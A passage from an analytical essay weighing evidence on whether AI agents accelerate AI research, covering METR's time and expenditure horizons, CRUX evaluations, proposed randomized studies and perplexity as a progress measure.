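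*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that in CRUX's shadow evaluations, agents were much weaker at deciding which ideas to pursue than their success on narrow, verifiable tasks might suggest. That success has led to speculation that recursive self-improvement is close.

The objection weakens the inference from METR's estimate to the claim that AI research as a whole goes twice as fast, but it doesn't refute the estimate itself, which is explicitly about well-specified tasks. If Anthropic moved staff and computing power towards skills that software can check, its index would rise faster even if its researchers had become no more productive.

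Evidence about who supplies the ideas supports the same conclusion. According to the Russian report on OpenAI's figures, OpenAI researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, said an agent had suggested important ideas. If good ideas are scarce, faster coding will help less and less. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

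### Evidence that would decide the question

To test Naam's explanation, an evaluator could draw a random sample of research tasks at one company, including those that researchers kept for themselves. Agents would attempt every task without help. The evaluator would time both newcomers and researchers who know the code, then grade the work by running automatic tests and asking researchers whether they would use it.

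If the horizon comes close to METR's when the evaluator uses newcomers' times and automatic tests, differences in measurement explain most of the gap. If agents still fail most tasks much shorter than METR's horizon, METR's tasks leave out an important part of the work. Testing each new model on the same sample would show how fast agents improve, unaffected by changes in what researchers delegate.

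Measuring AI's effect on research speed requires a comparison group. A company could randomly choose which teams get its newest model first, while the others keep the previous one. Taking agents away would give a clearer answer, but researchers would probably resist. In a survey at OpenAI, the median respondent said a team would give up 40% of its headcount to keep its agents for three months.

Studies should also measure an outcome other than scores on easily checked tasks. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. This is evidence, independent of benchmark tasks, that progress in pretraining has sped up. But perplexity misses everything a model learns in later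 training, and companies' figures are hard to compare because their data differ and their models divide up text differently. Perplexity also can't show whether AI caused the improvement.

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a first test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 of human labour. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest gain, about 1.5%.

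Those models are no longer the strongest, and training speed is easy to check, so the test can't settle how well agents handle open-ended research. It does include some of the search for ideas, because contributors told METR they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If current models have a much higher expenditure horizon than the older ones on this contest but not on research questions that need expert judgement, the critics are probably right that the acceleration is narrow.
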